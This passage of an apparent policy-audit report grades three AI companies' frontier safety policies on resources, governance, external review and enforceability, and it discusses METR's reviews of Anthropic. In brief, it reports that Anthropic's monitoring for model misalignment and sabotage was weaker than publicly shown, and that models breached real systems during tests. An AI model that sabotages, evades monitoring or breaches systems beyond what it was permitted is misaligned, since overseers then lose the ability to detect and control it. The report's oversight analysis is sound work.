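| Staff | 30 to 60 people at $1 million each | $30 million | $60 million |
| Computing power | 5% to 20% of $2 billion of monitored activity | $100 million | $400 million |
| Storage and software | Lump sum | $10 million | $40 million |
| Lost research time | 1,000 researchers, at $1 million a year each, lose one to three weeks | $19 million | $58 million |
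| Total | | $159 million | $558 million |

Computing power makes up 63% of the low cost estimate and 72% of the high one, so a company that disclosed only its headcount would leave out most of the cost. The estimate depends mainly on how much activity the company monitors. If the company monitored $10 billion of activity instead of $2 billion, the high estimate would rise to about $2.2 billion.

The table doesn't include the cost of releasing a model late. If a new model were expected to add $1 billion a month in revenue, a two-week delay would postpone roughly $460 million. Some of that would arrive later, but customers who had moved to a competitor might not come back. A company could reasonably report the expected delay in weeks instead of this figure.

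At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, and the amounts in the table range from 0.2% to 0.8% of that. This suggests that a company of this size could afford the monitoring, but it is not evidence that Anthropic spends anything close to these amounts. Even an estimate this rough would help a board, because it shows that the main decision is how much to monitor rather than how many people to hire.

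Making the estimate early could also save money. Anthropic told investors that its short-term computing contracts cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year terms. A safety team that can predict its needs has a better chance of getting the lower price.

### Whether companies should publish the figures

AI companies treat their budgets as trade secrets. This is reasonable for computing power, because a competitor that knew exactly how a company divided its chips could learn something about the size of its next model. Detailed figures on security staffing might also help an attacker.

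Disclosing a range would avoid most of these problems. If a company said that between 5% and 10% of its research computing went to safety, competitors would learn very little. Anthropic has already told investors how much it spent on short-term computing in one quarter and that it has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. A range for safety seems no more sensitive than those figures.

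A company could also show exact figures to an outside reviewer in confidence. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers who see Risk Reports with almost nothing removed. They may not reveal proprietary details such as a model's cost, but may otherwise publish their criticisms. Anthropic could also give them its safety budget and let them publish an opinion on whether it matched the plan. Alternatively, a company could show the figures to a regulator. All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires management to ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks get suitable staff, money and computing power.

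The harder problem is deciding what to count. An engineer who makes a model better at following instructions improves both the product and its safety. GAO avoided a similar problem in cybersecurity by asking only about the expensive initiatives. The same approach would suit AI companies, because the cost of an extra monitoring system is much easier to identify than the safety share of an engineer's salary.

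A company that wants to publish a total can choose a definition and keep to it. Even outsiders who disagree with the definition could then see whether the total rose or fell. They would need to watch for relabeling, because a company under pressure to reach 20% can do so by classifying more of its existing work as safety work.

Spending is also weak evidence of results. Automated red-teaming like Anthropic's might let a company improve its tests while cutting its testing budget, and a league table of safety spending would then rank it lower. A large team can spend years on research that doesn't work.

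This is a good argument against grading companies by their spending, but not for leaving resources out of the plan. A shortage of resources can show that a promise is unrealistic well before anyone can measure the result. If a company planned to monitor all its AI research by January and had assigned four people to the job in October, its board could tell before the deadline that something was wrong. Leike's complaint about chips was an early warning of this kind, and the public heard it only because he had resigned.

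### Grades

| Company | Grade | Main points covered | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partially addressed | Risks weighed against benefits; an officer who oversees allocation; controls on users; principles of risk management | Resources needed, their types and a link to a budget |
| OpenAI | Partially addressed | Attention in proportion to severity; controls on users; principles of risk management | Resources needed and a link to a budget |
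| Google DeepMind | Partially addressed | Security weighed against innovation; controls on users; principles of risk management | Resources needed and a link to a budget |

To get the top grade, each of the three policies would have to give some idea of what its expensive safeguards require and connect them to a budget. Anthropic's securities filings discuss its safety policy, but the policy and its companion documents do not refer to the filings or any other accounts. All three policies avoid the lowest grade because this characteristic includes principles of risk management, which their thresholds and safeguards clearly provide.

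Anthropic's phrase about "sufficient resources" gets credit as a way of allocating them because it makes a specific officer responsible. This was the closest decision. A stricter auditor would want a rule for dividing the resources, but the grade would be the same either way.

GAO gave the cybersecurity strategy the same middle grade. The companies' grades are based mostly on how they think about risk, and the documents contain almost no information about whether the promised safeguards have enough people and chips.

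## Who is responsible and who checks

Applied to AI companies, GAO's fifth characteristic concerns who decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, who advises and oversees that person, and how the company settles disagreements. Anthropic and OpenAI explain this in some detail. Both normally leave the decision to the chief executive, although at Anthropic a second officer must also approve. Their arrangements for outside checks are less settled. In autumn 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and disagreed with the company on some important points.

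### How Anthropic approves a model

Anthropic's most detailed procedure is for Risk Reports. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

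Sending the feedback is useful because directors can see what worried the staff, not just the edited version. But they see it after the decision. A company's board can normally order its chief executive to change course, though the policy doesn't describe how.

A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a model could seriously help someone build a weapon, but wanted to release it because competitors' models already gave similar help. The chief executive and the officer could not approve that report alone. The extra check is sensible, since almost any company in a race can argue that others are taking the same risks. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a "major role", so the chief executive and the officer could end up deciding whether they need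 the board's and the Trust's approval.

Anthropic can also release models between Risk Reports if the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the releases based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. The board and the Trust have no stated role in approving such a release. For models used only inside the company, Anthropic must discuss in the next Risk Report whether decisions that no report has covered still seem reasonable.

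The officer carries out the policy, interprets it, proposes changes to it, approves models and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Auditors like to have one person they can hold responsible, but this person will often be judging their own work. The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Both must approve a Risk Report, so a refusal by either should stop it, but the officer may find it hard to refuse against the wishes of the person who runs the company.

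### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests on a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a report on the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk.

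The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without its participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Members serve one-year terms, so leaders could replace a member within a year for objecting too often. But OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so there would be a record if a leader ignored its advice.

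OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about who can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's rule on marginal risk is looser. The company may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The policy doesn't require the board's approval, so the main check is the public announcement.

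In its governance framework, OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees risk for EU purposes. The framework refers readers to the main policy for how OpenAI decides on a release and has no procedure for disagreements between the Irish board and the parent company.

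Google DeepMind is much vaguer. It leaves approval of a safety case, the argument that a model's risk is acceptably low, to its corporate governance bodies. The February 2025 edition of its framework gave three examples: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so a reader could not tell whether one council was enough or all three had to agree. The current framework does not appear to explain who sits on the councils or who can overrule them.

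| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses | Internal experts | Internal testers and safeguards staff | Internal testers |
| Advises | Other staff, usually also trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, which may consult outsiders | No known rule |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate | Corporate governance bodies |
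| Is told | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | No known rule |
| Can overrule | Board and Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise not specified | Board | No known rule |
| Settles disagreements | Chief executive and officer together; no rule if they disagree | Group's chair, then leadership, then the board | No known rule |

### When Anthropic must let reviewers in

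Anthropic has to complete a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. "Significantly redacted" means that the public version leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

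The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report meets the condition on redactions. At least 200 employees also see the full text and can object, which is a good safeguard. Until July 2026 the full text went to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some material was too sensitive to share so widely.

Anthropic itself decides whether the condition on models is met. In November it declared that it had met the threshold because of the models it expected to build, a day after judging that its newest model probably had not. The review rule refers to a model, so Anthropic could argue that its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, covers no highly capable model and needs no outside review. In the policy's summary table, Anthropic promises review at this threshold and does not mention redactions, but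 according to a footnote the table adds no separate plans. Anthropic has invited reviewers without being obliged to, so the wording may never matter, but it would if the company wanted to keep a report private.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive has already approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the external review before the board and the Trust review the report, and it may make this a requirement.

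The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, point out disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk. They also judge whether the redactions were justified and whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements. Their published comments can include complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. This is probably the most valuable review rule because it doesn't depend on the company's view of its own models. The Trust can ask for a private review, though, so the public would not always learn the result.

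About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Auditors would call this a compliance audit. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report reached the Trust late, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes", such as whether the report underestimated a danger. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the findings.

OpenAI does not require any outside review. It will work with independent testers if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and if testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek expert opinions.

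### What auditors mean by independence

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, requires auditors to be independent and to look independent to an informed outsider. Before they start, they have to consider whether anything threatens their judgment, such as a financial interest, a close relationship with the people they are auditing, pressure over what to examine, or having to check their own earlier work. If they cannot reduce a threat enough, they should normally refuse the job.

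Anthropic's conditions for external reviewers address some conflicts of interest. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company, but the conditions don't mention friendships. The policy also warns against reviewers who depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A firm that earned 60% of its revenue from AI companies would pass that test, though few auditors would be comfortable with that much dependence.

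Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises harder questions about independence. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's, to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but neither exists yet.

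Payment alone doesn't show whether an evaluator is independent, because companies also pay the accounting firms that audit their books. But US securities rules generally bar those firms from doing business with their audit clients beyond ordinary purchases, and a regulator inspects their work. A joint investment program of this size would probably disqualify an accounting firm as auditor. AI evaluators have no such regulator, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Embedded evaluation is separate from the external reviews in Anthropic's policy, so the policy's conditions for reviewers may not apply to Accenture.

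### METR's review of misalignment risk

METR published three documents on Anthropic in October and November 2026, under different terms.

| Subject | Date | What METR used | Anthropic's rights over the text | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in the August Risk Report | October 20 | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; removed nothing | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
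| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence | Models probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |
| Automated research in the August Risk Report | November 5 | A private version of the report and other internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but the threshold may already have been crossed |

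In the August report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk in July was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

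This kind of low risk is much less reassuring. If models are safe mostly because they can't yet carry out serious sabotage, that reason for confidence goes away as they improve, and Anthropic's models are improving quickly.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version and concluded from them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have found this out. Still, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report and did not have the broader access that Anthropic announced in October. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept their conclusions.

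### METR's study of the pace of research

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a small team inside Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October for the larger study. The work took about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff. The team examined test results, staff numbers, training compute and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and employee surveys, but that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

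METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relied heavily on an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

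Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would leave it largely intact.

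METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

These central figures fall slightly short of Anthropic's threshold, which requires progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace, and the actual pace about 1.7 times that (2 ÷ 1.2). With such wide margins of error, the true ratio could easily be above 2.

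AP (2026) simplified METR's finding when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. That is a fair concern in a study of how a company sped up its R&D, but the removal means the public has to trust METR on evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

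METR handled the redactions much as a government auditor should. The Yellow Book requires auditors who leave out sensitive information to disclose that they have done so and explain why. METR did this and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR's estimate lacks a second opinion. Government audit organizations must have outside auditors review their work at least once every three years. A second group with the same access could check METR's estimate without publishing Anthropic's confidential information.

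### The August report's figure

METR also objected to how Anthropic described the acceleration in public. The public version of the August Risk Report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, whose own calculation gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

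The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate, but it was misleading because a reader would have assumed that Anthropic was comfortably below a threshold it thought it might already have passed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

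This disagreement affects whether external review is required. If Anthropic had concluded in August that a model had crossed the threshold, and the report was significantly redacted, it would have had to complete a full external review. Anthropic concluded otherwise, so METR's work was voluntary. The case for reviewing a company's judgment is strongest when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the requirement depends on the company's own conclusion.

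METR had found problems with this part of Anthropic's reporting before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February Risk Report. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR can evidently get a company to change its text without having the power to require it.

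### How much of a check METR is

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

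The point about authority is stronger. Like METR, GAO cannot force anyone to follow its advice, but federal law gives it a right to agency records, and Congress funds its work. METR needs each company's permission. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for these assessments but does receive access and free use of models. Because METR needs companies to invite it back, it has a reason to soften its criticism.

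METR publicly faulted the company's August wording and called the case against misalignment inadequate, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. It might not be equally frank about something worse, so a reader who worries about social ties can reasonably want reviewers from outside this small field as well. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

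METR's terms have improved since the October review. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio. None of these arrangements is in the policy, so Anthropic could end them without revising it.

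OpenAI and Google have allowed some similar scrutiny. Both took part, with Anthropic and Meta, in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that companies use internally.

### Staff who report problems

Employees often know about a broken promise long before an outside reviewer does. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name, and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate each report, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, both proven and unproven, and prompt notice of any proven breach that involves a material safety risk.

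Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, it posted a more detailed reporting policy that adds channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The main policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, though one would be easy to add. The chief executive makes the same decisions and has more power over the other recipients.

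OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework and promises to track and investigate them and to correct proven breaches. It leaves the details to a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and the framework does not require anyone to tell the board. Google DeepMind's framework does not appear to create a channel for reporting breaches, although Google may well have general channels that cover them.

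### Illinois's audit requirement

An Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits begin in 2028, a company will not be able to avoid outside scrutiny by concluding that its models are below a threshold or by choosing not to invite reviewers.

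How much these audits add will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checked whether a company had followed its published procedures would repeat the yearly review Anthropic already commissions. METR's most useful findings came from questioning the company's judgments, which takes more expertise and much better access than checking procedures. The timing is also awkward, because the first audits begin more than a year after Anthropic declared that its automated research threshold had been met.

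### Grades

| Company | Grade | Main points covered | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Addressed | Who drafts, approves and oversees; external reviewers; staff reports | None, on a lenient reading |
| OpenAI | Addressed | Who tests, advises, decides and can overrule; outside testers; staff reports | None, on a lenient reading |
| Google DeepMind | Partially addressed | Governance bodies that approve safety cases | Who leads; how the bodies work together; how they settle disagreements |

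Anthropic's most borderline grade was for how it resolves disagreements. It gets credit because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" and the officer settles questions about what the policy means. A stricter auditor would want a rule for when the two officials disagree.

The doubtful element for OpenAI was possible changes to the organization. OpenAI plans to decide how its governance should change for models that can work for long periods without human direction, and this barely earns credit under the 2004 rule. Anthropic earns credit for the same element because it plans to move external review ahead of the board's review. An auditor who did not accept such brief references would give both companies the middle grade.

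Google DeepMind might get a better grade if it could respond to a draft of the assessment, as White House officials did with GAO. Its councils may have clear rules that it has not published.

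## Carrying the policies out

GAO's sixth characteristic covers how a strategy fits with other plans and laws, and whether the people who carry it out can tell what to do. The three companies have connected their policies to many other documents, but it is harder to establish how firmly any of these bind the companies. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its central promise, and OpenAI came up against the strictest rule in its policy.

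### From policy to procedure

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models | Risk Reports; a system card for each new model | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards; model reports; system cards | Internal safety cases; model reports |
| Security standard | Current protections, known as ASL-3; Roadmap goals | Controls listed in an appendix; outside certification | Levels from RAND's scale |
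| Incident procedures | Process for reporting breaches of the policy | Two incident response plans, one for AI safety and one for cybersecurity | Monitoring after release; no named plan known |
| Legal compliance | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | No separate document known |

OpenAI gives its staff the fullest instructions. For each way a model could cause severe harm, they must identify a safeguard, choose how to measure its effectiveness and set a minimum level. If a severe risk develops suddenly, they can ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent decision. In its governance framework, OpenAI also outlines how it handles safety incidents. Response teams contain the problem and look for its cause, and the company checks whether the law requires a report. OpenAI does not publish the response plans, but a general description is enough for credit.

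The instructions are least detailed for the most dangerous models. For a model at the High level, OpenAI lists security controls, such as requiring several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. For a model at the Critical level, the main instruction is to halt development.

Anthropic's staff work mainly from the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations. The company no longer lists the controls it will need for future capability levels, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It relies instead on the "strong argument" for safety.

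That flexibility makes the work harder for the people who carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its planned security controls, which included requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Engineers can start building either of those at once, but before they can support a "strong argument", someone has to decide what would count as one. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ widely on this.

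When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. The company describes what such a plan usually contains, but it may not choose the specific safeguards until a model reaches the alert threshold. If the model is still far from the real threshold and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

### Disclosure laws and the document that binds

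California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will also require published frameworks and will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The EU's code of practice gives companies a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Williams and Freund note that the companies' voluntary policies were a foundation for the rules in all three places.

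OpenAI is the clearest about which document meets which law. Its governance framework is its official framework for California and, for the EU, a public summary of its Safety & Security Framework. It does not mention New York, and it promises to report incidents within "the required deadlines" without stating them.

The governance framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks almost word for word, but it omits OpenAI's strictest promise, which is to halt development at the Critical threshold. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises only not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If California enforces that framework, as the document OpenAI has designated, the promise to halt may not be enforceable. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices.

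Since August, OpenAI has also announced new safety requirements in articles on its website. One of them, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI published it on September 28 and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. An employee who looked up the rules in early December would have found a policy almost 20 months old and several newer articles. No known rule determines which applies when they differ.

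Anthropic separates its voluntary policy more clearly from its legal compliance documents, so the Frontier Compliance Framework is the place to start for finding out what California can enforce. This report doesn't grade that document, but a link to it is enough for this characteristic. Williams and Freund think the content of the Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect companies to report.

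Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document in a footnote, but is not known to explain in its framework which of its own legal duties the framework meets.

### How firm the promises are

Most of the promises come with a way out:

| Company | Promise | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintain or improve current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Details may change if the protection stays as strong |
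| Anthropic | Keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report | Report the deviation |
| OpenAI | Have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at High | Relax them if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI | Halt development at Critical | Specify safeguards that would be adequate |
| Google DeepMind | Apply the recommended security level | Judge a different level adequate |

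Anthropic's policy handles exceptions better than Google DeepMind's because Anthropic must report deviations, which at least leaves a record that outsiders can use. Google DeepMind can decide that its security is adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, and no known rule requires it to announce this decision. If every company reasoned this way, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others.

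Anthropic "expects" to meet its own recommendations on chemical and biological weapons but cannot guarantee it against attackers who keep adapting. This is honest, because no company can promise that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. Companies can, however, commit to specific actions, such as keeping a classifier running or publishing a report on time, and outsiders can check those commitments much more easily.

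### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic made a much stronger promise. It described version 2.2 of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic had committed, for more capable models, to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights (the fourth level on RAND's scale) and to a strong argument that the risks of automated AI research are contained. Both became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promised to keep its existing protections regardless of what others do, and it added the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

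Anthropic's reason was the collective action problem, including the fear that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that some of the higher security standards were not currently achievable. According to Williams and Freund, he said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

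The old promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But this was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. Some of those people have since lost trust in the company's promises.

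Williams and Freund raise several other objections. A public promise to pause made it harder to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning that could have pushed governments to act. Anthropic will not achieve the same effect by calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while defending the release. Other companies may treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own policies. Anthropic could also have made more commitments without waiting for competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing its most capable models. They also argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

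They nevertheless ended up more favorable than they began. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Dropping the promise openly seemed better to them than either option, particularly since Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection.

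The defense is persuasive about candor but less so about safety. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its recommendation for the industry at that point was security at roughly RAND's fourth level, but it had not promised to reach that level itself. The rewrite probably raised Anthropic's grade on this characteristic even as it weakened the company's main promise, because the Roadmap and the Risk Reports are the kind of supporting plans GAO looks for. GAO's criteria measure whether a plan is usable, so a modest plan can score well.

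### Clauses on competitors

Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at its level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. In the first case, the delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, but this does not necessarily involve a delay.

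The promises to delay leave out the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. Suppose four companies have models past the threshold and three can make strong arguments for safety. The fourth cannot, so Anthropic has no duty to match the careful ones. Anthropic has no clear lead either, so neither promise applies. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses do not cover.

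OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. OpenAI starts from a fixed standard and may lower it, with a public announcement, in response to a competitor. Anthropic starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it if others do. Williams and Freund describe the rewrite as this change of starting point. OpenAI's approach is easier to monitor because the full standard applies unless the company announces otherwise. It is not known to have made such an announcement. If Anthropic announces nothing, the conditions may not have been met, or the company may have been unable to tell whether they were.

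Google DeepMind also takes other companies' safeguards into account, but sets no such fixed conditions. It points out that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

### Who may change the rules

After Anthropic's board approves a change to the policy, the company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences. No minimum notice is required, so outsiders may learn of a change only when it takes effect.

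A company may change a standard just before it has to meet that standard. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It explained that the weapons danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The explanation is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it months earlier.

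At OpenAI, company leaders decide on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The chief executive can therefore change the rules that govern his own decisions, although the board can reverse the change. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, but OpenAI is not known to have published the outcome. In May, OpenAI still called the framework its foundation, which suggests that someone had considered revising the text and decided against it.

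OpenAI has stricter rules for amending its governance framework. Its lawyers oversee updates, two boards see any material change, and the company must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. OpenAI has again put the stronger procedure in the document that covers its legal duties, even though the other document makes the stronger promises.

Google DeepMind promises to review its framework "periodically". Its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists the versions, which are seven to nine months apart. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin.

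### Plan and execution

Auditors judge a plan and its execution separately because the two need different evidence. They can grade a plan by reading it, but they have to examine records and interview staff to find out whether anyone followed it. Combining the two grades would also reward vagueness, because a company could avoid being marked down for late tests by promising them "as appropriate" instead of every three months.

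Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so it is hard to call these incidents violations of the policy. That difficulty reflects a gap in the plan and is not evidence that Anthropic carried the plan out well.

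The following cases show which sentences in the policies worked when a company had to apply them. They do not affect the grades.

### Anthropic's 2024 shortfalls

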